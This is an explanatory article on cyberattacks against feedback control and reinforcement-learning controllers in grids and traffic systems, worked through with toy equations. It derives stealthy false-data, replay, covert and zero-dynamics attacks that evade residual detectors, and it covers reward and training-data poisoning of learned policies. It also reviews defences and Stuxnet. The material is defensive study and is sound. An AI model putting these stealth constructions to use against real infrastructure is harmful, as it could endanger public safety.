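# Reinforcement learning in power grids and traffic systems: attacks on feedback control and defences against them

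## Feedback control, reinforcement learning and the points where an attacker can enter

Power grids and traffic networks are cyber-physical systems, in which networked computers measure and steer physical processes. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006, but automatic feedback control, the technique these systems use, goes back at least to the steam governor of 1788 (Cardenas, 2021, *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area*). The parts of a control system now exchange data over computer networks, often of the same kind that offices use. Researchers have also begun to train some controllers by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Both changes give attackers new ways to enter the system.

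A feedback loop has five parts. The plant is the physical process under control. Sensors measure it, and an estimator turns their noisy, incomplete measurements into a best guess at the plant's state. Engineers leave the estimator out of simple loops, where this step is trivial. A controller compares the guess with a target and issues a command, which an actuator, such as a valve or a signal light, carries out. The sensors then measure the plant's response, and the cycle repeats. Operators usually watch the process and change settings through a supervisory system above the loop, called SCADA in the power industry.

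### One loop from a grid and one from a road

An electricity grid must hold its frequency steady, at 60 Hz in North America. Frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when supply runs short. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes several layers of control that differ mainly in speed. The inertia of spinning generators acts within the first 12 seconds, with no computer involved. Governors at individual power plants adjust output over roughly 10 to 60 seconds, which stops a fall in frequency but does not bring it back to 60 Hz. Automatic generation control does that over one to ten minutes. Its measurements travel to a central control room and its commands travel back out, so it gives a network attacker more opportunities than a governor that senses frequency locally.

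The control room typically polls its meters every two to six seconds. From the readings, software computes the area control error (ACE), the number of megawatts by which a region misses its obligations to its neighbours. Without two small correction terms the formula is

$$\text{ACE} = (\text{actual} - \text{scheduled net outflow}) - 10B\,(\text{actual} - \text{scheduled frequency})$$

where B, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, fixes how much the region must help when frequency drifts. NERC's own example is a region with B = −50 that has bought 300 MW. In fact 310 MW are flowing in, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. The ACE is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the region should generate 5 MW more. Suppose now that the frequency reading is wrong by 0.02 Hz and 60.03 arrives instead. The same formula gives −10 + 15 = +5 MW, which calls for less generation in a region that is already short. The software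 has worked exactly as designed.

At an intersection, the plant is the set of queues, the sensors are vehicle detectors and the actuator is the signal. The archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes the usual logic. A vehicle at a detector places a "call", the controller's record that someone is waiting, which acts as a very simple estimator. The green then lasts for a set minimum, typically 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast major road and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. Further vehicles extend it until the gap between calls grows too long or the green reaches its maximum time. More advanced adaptive systems, which National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* defines as operating without time-of-day plans, forecast arrivals and rearrange the phases. According to FHWA, they respond to changes in demand within a few seconds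 to a minute.

One purpose of the maximum green is to guard against broken detectors, which could otherwise hold a light green indefinitely. The same limit applies when an attacker holds a detector "on". Signals on a fixed schedule need no detectors, and the manual lists their immunity to detector failure as an advantage, but they cannot respond to an unplanned change in traffic.

### A worked example

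A plant with a single variable is enough to show what false data does. Let x be the deviation from the target and u the command:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t)$$

Without control, any deviation x grows by 10% a step. The controller applies u = −0.6y, where y is the sensor reading. If the sensor is accurate, y equals x, so x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) and the deviation halves at each step.

Now an attacker adds a constant d to the reading, so that y = x + d. Substituting gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6d, which settles at x = −1.2d, while the display settles at y = −0.2d. If d = 10 and x starts at zero, the true deviation runs −6, −9, −10.5 and on towards −12. The display jumps to 10, then reads 4, 1 and −0.5 before settling at −2. To an operator this looks like a disturbance that the controller has handled well. Once the system settles, the true deviation is six times the displayed one, and the controller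 caused it by responding as designed to a false reading.

An attacker can disrupt the plant without false data by cutting the control signal. With u = 0, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, in ten steps. An office server that loses its network connection for ten steps usually comes back unchanged, whereas the plant has a larger deviation to correct when the signal returns.

Delay is the less obvious case, in which every reading is true but old. If the controller acts on readings one step late, the loop overshoots but still settles. If they are two steps late, the loop oscillates and the swings grow by about 0.4% a step. At three steps late, the swings grow by about 8% a step, nearly as fast as a deviation grows with no control.

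A defender who knows the plant equation can predict the next reading as 1.1y(t) + u(t) and subtract this prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. A constant false offset d produces a residual of d when it starts and −0.1d at every later step. With d = 10, the residual spikes to 10 and then stays at −1. If ordinary noise is around ±2, only the spike stands out, and an attacker who knows the equation can vary d over time to make the attack even harder to detect from the residual.

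### How this differs from protecting an office network

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, ranks the confidentiality and integrity of data highest for IT, where the main damage is a delay to business. For OT, it ranks human safety first and protection of the process second, and it treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

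As in the worked example, a false measurement in an automatic loop becomes a physical action at the next control step with no person in between, whereas a falsified entry in an office database often does nothing until somebody reads it and acts on it.

Repair is also slower. Rebooting is routine in IT but often unacceptable for a process that must run continuously. NIST notes that operators may have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and that both vendor and user need to test updates thoroughly. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer rebooted after a patch. Equipment also typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in IT, and Cardenas puts the lifetime of most industrial control assets at 25 years or more. Known weaknesses therefore remain unfixed for a long time. A learned controller probably has the same problem, since a retrained neural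 network is a software change like any other.

Control loops are also sensitive to timing. According to NIST's comparison, IT systems can tolerate some delay, but high delay is unacceptable in OT, and simulations support this. In one scenario of *From Balance to Breach* (2025), a study of attacks on grid batteries, a 4-second delay between sensor and controller made the grid's frequency oscillate with growing amplitude. A delay after the controller had essentially the same effect, as one would expect in a closed loop. Four seconds is not a general threshold, however. Random delays spread between 0 and 12 seconds did not destabilise the study's default system, while delays between 8 and 12 seconds sometimes set off oscillations.

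*Modeling the dynamics and control of power systems* (2020) explains how delayed corrections can make a grid unstable. A grid has natural periods at which it swings, and a correction that arrives half a period late pushes in the direction the frequency is already moving. In a four-node model, some delays therefore amplified disturbances, while others improved stability. Averaging the frequency measurements over a long enough window removed the instability whatever the delay. This is a simple remedy where a slower response is tolerable.

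*Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) examines attacks that hold back genuine control signals, possibly for hours. By the time a delayed command takes effect, generation and consumption may have changed so much that the command destabilises the grid. In the study's comparison, delaying a command disturbed the load by a larger amount, and for longer, than blocking it. Authentication alone does not prevent this, because a late message still comes from the right sender. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) describes such attacks as a major threat, especially to microgrids, which are small local grids that can run disconnected from the main grid.

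The size of a large grid also makes it physically hard to destabilise. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* cites an estimate that shifting frequency by 1 Hz would require control over 2 to 3.5 times the containment reserve, the capacity that operators hold ready to arrest such deviations. Cardenas describes a simulation study which showed that hundreds of thousands of hijacked water heaters and air conditioners could destabilise a grid. He also describes a follow-up which found that causing a blackout of the whole system this way would be very difficult, partly because grids automatically disconnect some customers when frequency falls too low. However, these protections provide only partial security against attacks, because engineers designed them for independent, accidental failures. The safety analysis does not describe a grid whose protective equipment an attacker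 can reconfigure.

Defenders can use the system's physical behaviour as evidence, in addition to network logs. If a valve opens and the tank's level does not rise, then the command, the valve or the sensor is at fault, whatever the logs show. Control networks also have fewer users than office networks, and their machines exchange messages at fixed intervals, so unusual traffic is easier to spot.

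### Reinforcement learning in brief

In the worked example, an engineer chose the factor −0.6 by hand, whereas reinforcement learning finds such a rule by trial and error. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the true condition of the plant, and the observation is whatever part of it reaches the controller. The controller chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The policy is the rule the controller uses to turn observations into actions. In the example, x is the state, y is the observation, u is the action, and "multiply by −0.6" is the policy. A sensible reward is −x², which is highest when the deviation is zero.

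Training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

The toy plant is simple enough to work this out on paper. Under the old policy with an honest sensor, deviations halve at each step, so the return from deviation x comes to −1.29x² when γ = 0.9. It follows that

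$$Q(x,u) = -x^2 - 1.16\,(1.1x + u)^2$$

which is greatest at u = −1.1x. That is a better policy than the old one, as it removes any deviation in a single step. Many learning algorithms amount to repeating this improvement, with samples of experience in place of the algebra. Deep reinforcement learning stores the Q-function or the policy in a neural network, because the states of a real grid or road network are far too many to tabulate.

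With the attacker back in, the improved policy gives u = −1.1(x + d). The plant now settles at −1.1d and the display shows −0.1d, so the optimal controller ends up almost as far off as the hand-made one, while the display looks more reassuring than before. Training did not penalise reliance on the sensor, because the sensor was accurate throughout.

With a linear rule, a small false offset causes a proportionally small error. Neural networks, however, can be highly sensitive to small changes in their inputs, as Wu and colleagues recount from earlier work on image classifiers and similar models. A policy built on a neural network may therefore switch to a quite different action after a change that would look like noise.

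### Where a policy is open to attack

For an ordinary control loop, Cardenas marks eight points of attack: the sensors, the controller, the actuators, the links into and out of the controller, the plant itself, the supervisory system and the link to it. Wu and colleagues name five targets in reinforcement learning, namely the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For a learned controller in a grid or at an intersection, the practical list looks like this:

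- Observations. The attacker alters what reaches the policy and leaves its code and weights alone, as with the offset d. This may not even take a computer intrusion. Cardenas describes researchers who disturbed a drone's gyroscope with sound from a speaker.
- Actions. The policy selects a sound command, and the attacker changes, delays or blocks it on the way to the actuator.
- Rewards. Reversing the sign of the reward in the example would train a policy to increase the deviation. The exposure ends when training ends, unless the controller goes on learning in service.
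- Training data. Doctored logs, or a doctored simulator, yield a policy that has the fault built in before anybody installs it.
- The model file. A trained network is a file of numbers, and whoever can overwrite the file has replaced the controller. Here the ordinary tools of IT security, such as access control and digital signatures, fit the problem well.

Reinforcement learning adds the reward and the training data to the points where an attacker can enter a feedback control system. The other entry points were already known, though an attacker may be able to achieve new things through them.

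The attacker's knowledge of the controller matters as much as the point of entry. A white-box attacker knows the policy's internal weights and can calculate which small change in the input will shift the action most. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has to learn from the controller's behaviour. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that needed no access to the controllers' internals. It used demonstrations of normal, safe behaviour to work out false observations that led the controllers into safety violations, including on a physical mobile robot. The attack was tested on robots rather than on power grids or traffic systems.

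Whether an attack is realizable is a separate matter. A realizable attack stays within the changes that an adversary could make through a real sensor, message or device. The framework that Liberati, Garone and Di Giorgio (2021), in *Review of Cyber-Physical Attacks in Smart Grids*, take over from earlier work by Teixeira and others makes the point precise. It describes attackers by what they know of the system, what they can read while it runs and what they can change. The corrupted measurements are

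$$\tilde{y} = y + \Gamma b$$

where b is the false signal and Γ, a matrix of zeros and ones, picks out the measurements within the attacker's reach. An experiment that nudges every input of a policy at once assumes access to all of them, while somebody with one hijacked detector has access to one. White-box and black-box attackers alike can be under this restriction or free of it. An unrestricted white-box result is best read as a worst case, useful for finding weaknesses and a poor guide to what is likely to happen on a particular road.

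In the same framework, an attack succeeds if it drives the plant out of its safe region, and it is stealthy if the residual stays within the alarm threshold. If the worked example has a safe band of ±10 and an alarm threshold of ±2, the offset d = 10 succeeds, since x passes −10 on its way to −12. It is not stealthy, because the initial spike in the residual sets off the alarm.

### Controller, attacker and defender

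*Reinforcement Learning for IoT Security* (Uprety and Rawat) describes cyber-physical systems as the Internet of Things with feedback and control. The survey is about using reinforcement learning for protection, but in several of its power grid examples the attacker uses it. It helps to distinguish these roles, because "reinforcement learning threatens the grid" can mean two unrelated things.

When a learned policy controls the plant, the risk is that someone will deceive it or that it will fail without an attack. Attackers can also use a learning program to search for damaging actions, and their target may contain no machine learning. In one study that Uprety and Rawat summarise, a program earned a reward for blacking out a simulated grid while switching off as few lines as possible. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program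 trained in simulation to tamper with vehicles' actuators while staying hard to detect.

Defenders can use reinforcement learning to detect an attack or limit the damage. Uprety and Rawat's survey describes a detector that chooses between continuing to take measurements and stopping to declare an attack. Its training balances false alarms against delay. The policy in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) limits damage by setting how fast batteries charge or discharge, based on the state of the grid after an attack. Its reward is the negative of total operating cost.

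A learning attacker needs to find only one damaging sequence to demonstrate a weakness, provided the simulator is faithful, whereas a defender has to cope with attackers it was not trained against. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to an earlier secure controller for vehicles, whose designers built it around one learned attacker and did not discuss how it would perform against others. An attacker can also falsify the observations that a learned defender uses. Uprety and Rawat found very few studies that had applied reinforcement learning under adversarial conditions, and listed robustness to such conditions as an open problem.

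## False measurements that agree with the physics, and the limits of detecting them, since 2009

Power engineers were dealing with bad measurements long before they worried about attackers. Meters drift and break, so a control room collects more readings than it needs and checks them against one another. The software that does this, a state estimator, combines readings from across the grid to estimate the voltages, which determine how power flows. Operators use the estimate to work out, for example, whether the grid would survive the loss of a generator. A faulty reading usually disagrees with the rest, so the software finds it and discards it. Engineers had also developed methods for detecting groups of faulty readings that hide one another. Readings from a tampered meter seemed to be another kind of bad data, so the same check should have caught them.

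Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can get false measurements past the check for bad data every time.

### Why the residual stays the same

The estimator in their analysis uses a linear model of the grid:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown voltage angles, and e is meter error. The matrix H follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Engineers call this the DC model. It ignores reactive power, and they use it because the full nonlinear equations can be too slow to solve for a large grid. The best guess at x is the weighted least-squares estimate

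$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z$$

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain, and the software raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold τ. Unlike the residual in the earlier worked example, this one compares readings taken at the same moment.

Now the attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings. Suppose that a = Hc for some c of the attacker's choosing. Then

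$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

because the matrices in front of c cancel. The new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the old residual. The estimate has moved by c, and no choice of τ helps. The amounts Hc are exactly what the meters would have added if the grid's state had really changed by c, so the readings still agree with one another. Earlier methods differed in how they tracked down the faulty meter, but Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of them used this same test to decide whether there was a fault at all.

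The effect appears with just two equally accurate meters that measure the same quantity. H is then a column of two ones, and the estimate is the average of the readings. If both meters read 10 and the attacker adds 3 to both, the estimate is 13 and both residuals are zero. If the attacker adds 3 to only one, the estimate is 11.5 and the residuals are +1.5 and −1.5. These residuals may set off the alarm, but they are the same size, so an operator cannot tell which meter is wrong. With a third meter that also reads 10, the estimate would be 11, and the operator could identify the false meter by its residual of 2, compared with −1 for each of the others.

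Liu and colleagues proved that controlling any m − n + 1 meters is always enough for this attack, where m is the number of meters and n is the number of unknown angles. That is 824 meters in a standard test model with 300 nodes, 1,122 meters and 299 unknown angles. An attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer, because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby angles. Four meters were enough to introduce some error in the test systems, and in the 300-node system ten were enough in most cases to shift one chosen angle by a chosen amount. With meters picked at random, the attacker typically needed 30 to 70% of them.

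The paper acknowledges that the attack has two demanding requirements. The attacker has to know H, which power companies generally keep secret, and has to alter the readings before the estimator uses them. On the first requirement, the paper mentions a mapping product that listed every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America. Moving target defence changes the grid's configuration to try to make such knowledge out of date. The paper's simulations all used the DC model and measured errors in the estimate. They did not cover what an operator or a control program would do with a false estimate.

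### Attacks on a plant that moves

A detector that also checks how readings change over time is harder to fool. In the earlier worked example, the plant was x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), the controller applied u = −0.6y, and a constant false offset of 10 caused a spike in the residual that revealed it. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe how an attacker can avoid the spike by phasing the offset in. Suppose the attacker starts at zero and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 10 at each step. The residual caused by an offset d is d(t+1) − 1.1d(t), which now starts at 1 and drifts to −1. With an alarm threshold of ±2, the attack on its own never triggers an alarm, yet the true deviation still leaves the safe band of ±10 on its way to −12. The attacker needs only limited knowledge of the plant and does not have to read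 any data from it. The paper's experiments, on a laboratory rig of connected water tanks under wireless control, included this kind of slow bias.

A replay attack requires even less knowledge. The attacker records the sensor readings, then feeds the recording to the controller while doing something else to the plant. The Stuxnet malware had a mode of this kind. The attacker has to be able to read and overwrite the sensor channels, and in general all of them, because an untouched sensor would show the plant's true state. In the one-variable plant, the controller responds to the recorded readings with the same commands as before, so the readings and commands are consistent and the residual is ordinary noise, except perhaps for a small jump where the recording starts. But the plant no longer has feedback, so any gap between the true deviation and the recorded one grows by 10% a step. A gap of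 1 passes 10 within 25 steps even if the attacker does nothing further.

Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, worked out a more ambitious version, the covert attack. The attacker adds a signal to the commands, uses a model of the plant to calculate what that signal does to the measurements, and subtracts the effect from the readings. For the one-variable plant, let m be the added command and s the displacement that it causes, so that

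$$s(t+1) = 1.1\,s(t) + m(t)$$

The controller receives y = x − s. Subtracting the equation for s from the one for x gives y(t+1) = 1.1y(t) + u(t), which is the equation of the plant without an attack. An attacker who adds 12 to one command and −1.2 to each command after that moves the plant by 12 and holds it there. The displayed deviation goes to zero while the true deviation goes to 12, and the attack does not change the residual.

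Smith demonstrated this on a simulated irrigation system with two canals and two gates. The attacker lowered the water in one canal by 10 centimetres while the controller received readings that matched its target. The largest visible trace was a 3-centimetre error in the other canal's reading, which lasted ten minutes after the attack began. The simulation left out sensor noise, and Smith judged that ordinary noise and small disturbances would have hidden the error.

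The two papers differ on how much a covert attacker must know. Teixeira and colleagues place the attack at the far end of their scale, where the attacker has full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector. Smith's derivation needs only the plant model, as the algebra above confirms, since it does not include the controller's rule. The model can be imperfect, provided its errors are smaller than those the controller's designers allowed for. The attack is difficult because the attacker needs access to both commands and readings and must alter them together.

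A zero-dynamics attack alters only the commands and leaves every sensor honest. It exploits plants in which some internal movement can cancel out before it reaches a sensor. Take a plant with two deviations, p and q, of which only p has a sensor:

$$p(t+1) = 0.5\,p(t) + q(t) + u(t), \qquad q(t+1) = 0.5\,q(t) - 0.7\,u(t)$$

Without an attack, both deviations die out. If the attacker adds −q to the command, the two influences on p cancel and p stays at zero, but the same command raises q by 20% at each step. The attacker does not need to measure q, because they can compute the whole sequence beforehand (−0.1, −0.12, −0.144 and so on). The cancellation is exact only if q starts at 0.1. If q starts at zero, p briefly deviates from zero, but in this example by no more than 0.1, assuming that the controller does not react to the deviation. After 26 steps, q has passed 11.

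The growth factor, 1.2 here, is called a zero of the plant. According to Teixeira and colleagues, the attack grows geometrically if the zero's magnitude is greater than 1 and fades if it is smaller, so the attack poses little threat to many plants. The attacker must know the plant's dynamics exactly, but doesn't need to know the controller or the detector. In one variant, the attacker only needs to know one part of the plant and control the actuators there, provided that the disturbance cancels before it spreads to the rest.

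### Conditions for detection

These attacks all rely on the same fact, that an attack is undetectable if the readings it produces could also have come from the untouched plant starting from some other state. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned this into conditions that an engineer can check. They studied what the best possible detector could do against an attacker who knows everything, including the plant's state at every moment.

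A detector that treats each moment separately, as a grid's bad-data check does, misses false readings whenever some state of the plant would explain them, which is close to what Liu and colleagues had found. It also misses every attack on the physical state itself, because sensors that haven't been tampered with report a real disturbance consistently.

For a detector that knows the plant's dynamics and follows the readings over time, undetectable attacks exist if and only if there are a number s, a direction g and a nonzero state x with

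$$(sI - A)\,x = B g, \qquad C x + D g = 0$$

The matrix A describes how the plant evolves, and C describes what the sensors measure. B and D specify which states and readings, respectively, the attacker can alter. The first equation describes a disturbance that keeps its shape and is multiplied by s at each step. The second requires the disturbance to have no net effect on the readings. A number s that satisfies both equations is called an invariant zero, and the 1.2 in the example is one. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) had already stated the same condition for power grids.

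The condition also identifies attacks that are easy to miss. If the attacker can alter only the sensor in the one-variable plant, B is zero and the equations hold with s = 1.1 and g = −x. The false signal then grows by 10% a step, the same rate as the plant's own deviations. If it starts at 0.1, the residual is 0.1 once and zero afterwards. The controller keeps the displayed value near zero by pushing the true deviation in the opposite direction to the false signal, and that deviation passes 10 after about 49 steps. The attack works because the plant is inherently unstable. On a plant whose deviations shrink by themselves, the false signal would have to shrink too, and the attack would fail.

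Identifying the compromised components is harder than detecting an attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an attack on k components can escape identification exactly when some set of at most 2k components allows an undetectable attack. Two meters together allow such an attack, which is why nobody could trace the alarm when one of the two was false. Checking a large system this way is laborious because the engineer has to rule out every combination. With 100 states and readings and three compromised components, there are about 1.2 billion sets of six to examine.

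As a worst case, the results for an attacker who knows everything show where extra or better protected sensors would help, since removing every invariant zero removes every perfectly hidden attack. But they are too optimistic about detection. Real plants are noisy, so real detectors have thresholds, and an attack can stay below a threshold without being perfectly hidden. The slow bias is one such attack, and it can succeed even on a plant that passes the algebraic test.

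One defence is to change what the sensors measure. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) proposes running an auxiliary system, designed to have no zero dynamics, alongside the plant. A false command that does not change the plant's output then shows up in the auxiliary output.

### Watermarks and their cost

Replay attacks work because recorded measurements still fit the controller's current commands. The controller can break that fit by adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to each command. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) describes how the controller then checks whether the plant responds to the watermark as its model predicts. A recording can be detected because it contains the plant's response to an old watermark instead of the current one.

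In the one-variable plant, suppose natural noise has variance 1 and the watermark has variance 0.4. When the sensor readings are genuine, the controller subtracts the watermark it added, so the residual still has variance 1. Under replay, the residual contains the old watermark minus the new one, and its variance rises to 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. A detector that averages over a few dozen steps can usually tell 1.8 from 1.

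With a watermark, the controller constantly disturbs its own plant, even when no one is attacking. In this example, the variance of the true deviation goes up by 40%. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) shows that the standard penalty for poor control, which combines squared deviations and squared commands, increases in direct proportion to the watermark's variance. In the paper's own example, the increase is also 40%. The statistical evidence of a replay fades to nothing without a watermark, but a watermark keeps it above a minimum that is also proportional to the watermark's variance. Halving that variance therefore halves both the added penalty and the evidence guaranteed per step.

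Whether watermarking's effect on control is acceptable depends on what the plant's operators most want to avoid. According to *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026), most work on watermarks has assumed controllers that minimise an average cost. The paper takes a first step towards watermarks for risk-sensitive controllers, which give extra weight to rare large deviations. POWER magazine's *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports practical tests of watermarking on automatic generation control and on the electronics that connect small energy sources to the grid.

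Watermarks do not stop a covert attack. The watermark reaches the real plant, and the attacker subtracts only the effect of the added command from the readings, so the controller still receives the expected response to the watermark. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved the general result for linear systems. The responses to the watermark and the attack add up, so an attack that cancels its own effect on the readings does so whatever the watermark is, and the attacker does not need to know it. Against an all-knowing attacker, a watermark therefore adds nothing to a detector that already uses a model of the dynamics, and replay is a comparatively weak attack. Watermarking is still worthwhile for an operator who expects intruders with little knowledge of the plant.

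### Attackers who learn the plant by listening

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analysed an attacker who can read both commands and sensor data but does not at first know the plant's dynamics. The attacker listens and estimates how the plant responds, then takes over both channels, drives the plant towards damage and sends the controller readings from a simulation based on the estimate. Watermarking no longer helps, because the attacker reads the commands and the simulated plant can respond to the watermark too.

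The error in the attacker's estimate remains. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.1 and the attacker's estimate is 1.15. The simulated readings v follow v(t+1) = 1.15v(t) + u(t) plus artificial noise. When the controller subtracts its own prediction, the residual is that noise plus 0.05v. If the noise and the readings are both about 1, no single step looks suspicious, but the excess accumulates over many steps. The detector in this study checks whether the residual's variance over a long window matches the known variance of the plant's noise. The study showed that learning attackers can outperform replay attackers on linear plants, and that the controller can lower their chances of success by adding a signal to its commands that interferes with the learning.

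Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculated how long such an attacker can stay hidden. Each step of the attack gives the controller an average amount of evidence equal to

$$\frac{(\text{estimation error} \times v)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the noise variance, and the controller can decide once the total reaches about log(1/ε), where a smaller ε means greater confidence. For the numbers above and roughly 95% confidence (ε = 0.01), that takes about 2,600 steps. If the attacker halves the error, it takes about four times as long.

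For ordinary estimation methods, the attacker's squared error is inversely proportional to the time spent listening. An attacker who listens twice as long can therefore stay undetected for roughly twice as long, and Rangi and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, no attacker in the class they studied can do better. The controller can speed up detection by using larger commands, which make the simulated readings larger and the error easier to notice. Larger commands use more energy, and the paper derives a minimum for that energy.

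Access control and encryption matter here, which a purely physical analysis might miss. Listening does no damage and leaves no trace in the residual, but the length of this phase largely determines how well the attacker can hide later. The analysis assumes that the controller knows the plant exactly, which gives the defender a generous advantage. The justification is that engineers have usually tuned a controller to its plant over a long period.

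### Detection without a model of the plant

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no plant equation. Its learned Q-function scores actions by their expected return but does not predict the next reading. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) developed a test that uses the Q-function in place of a model.

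The test relies on the Bellman equation, a consistency rule for returns. The value of an action should equal, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For each step the controller computes the Bellman deviation

$$d = \hat{Q}(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat{V}(x')$$

where r is the reward received, x′ is the next reported state, γ is the discount factor and V̂(x′) is the learned value of the best action there. If an action is worth 20, the reward is 2 and γ is 0.9, the next state should be worth 20 on average. If the reported next states are worth 18 on average instead, the mean deviation is 20 − 2 − 16.2 = 1.8. Single deviations scatter widely because both plants and rewards are noisy, so the controller averages them separately for each combination of state and action and discards combinations with too few visits. It declares an attack if the largest average,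 ignoring sign, exceeds

$$(1+\gamma)\,\bar{\epsilon}$$

where ε̄ is an upper estimate of the error in the learned Q-function. The threshold follows directly from the formula. The first term can be wrong by at most ε̄ and the last by at most γε̄, so without an attack the averages end up inside it. With γ = 0.9 and ε̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.95.

The attacker, as before, listens first and then sends simulated states based on estimated transition probabilities. Errors in those probabilities shift the average deviation. The smallest such shift over all combinations of state and action is the minimum value drift:

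$$\Phi_{\min} = \min_{x,u}\,\bigl|(p - \hat{p})\cdot(r + \gamma V)\bigr|$$

Here p and p̂ are the true and the attacker's probabilities for the next state. Rani and Franceschetti proved that the test can guarantee detection without false alarms, with high probability over a long enough run, if and only if

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar{\epsilon}$$

which is 1.9 for the same numbers. The factor of two is there because the controller's own errors can hide up to 0.95 of the shift, and what is left still has to exceed 0.95.

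This condition is demanding because Φ_min is a minimum. If the attacker has learned even one combination perfectly, Φ_min is zero and the guarantee is lost, although the test may still detect the attack elsewhere. The attacker's model can also be wrong in ways that do not affect value. Suppose that an action leads with equal probability to states worth 8 or 12, counting the reward on the way, and the attacker always reports a state worth 10. The average is right, so the deviation is zero. These false states agree with the value function in much the same way as the false data in Liu and colleagues' attack agreed with H. A detector with a full model of the plant would easily detect the false states.

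An attacker can also switch the attack on and off. If the attack is active for a fraction ν of the time, the condition becomes νΦ_min > 2(1+γ)ε̄. With Φ_min = 4 in the same example, the guarantee does not cover an attack that is active less than 47.5% of the time, though such an attack would presumably also do damage more slowly.

The main result on learning times is that the controller's training time has to grow only in proportion to the attacker's listening time. No detector can improve on that rate, and detectors that know the plant's equations have the same one. The constant in front is less encouraging, because the required training time is proportional to

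$$\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

times the attacker's listening time. This factor is about 9 at γ = 0.4 and 3,610 at γ = 0.9. Controllers that have to plan many steps ahead need a high γ, and for them a head start of the necessary size may be hard to obtain. The guarantee also comes without a deadline. It holds as the attack goes on indefinitely, and a real plant could leave its safe region first.

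There is little experimental evidence so far. Rani and Franceschetti simulated a random walk over 11 positions with three actions and γ = 0.4. They first trained the controller on 5,000 steps and the attacker on 1,000. The largest average deviation stayed below the threshold without an attack and rose above it during one. They then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of training times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was a straight line, as the theory predicts.

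The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, which the controller can tabulate. A grid's frequencies and voltages vary continuously, so the same state hardly ever recurs, leaving nothing for the test to average. The test's threshold also depends on a bound on the error in the controller's Q-function. A controller for such a plant would normally store that function in a neural network, whose error is much harder to bound than a table's. Rani and Franceschetti list continuous states and neural networks as future work.

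## What attacks on working grids and roads have done, 2010 to 2026

Few real attackers have used replay or covert attacks. Most of those who reached control equipment opened breakers, stopped controllers or erased software. Staff soon noticed the failures, even when they did not suspect an attack.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-documented real attack on a feedback loop. It targeted the Siemens controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control-system specialist Ralph Langner described two versions. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to both the controller's own program and the operators' screens, while it closed valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges. The later version changed the speed of the rotors. Iran replaced about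 1,000 centrifuges around that time, but it is uncertain how many of them Stuxnet had damaged. Journalists citing unnamed officials have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and neither government has acknowledged it.

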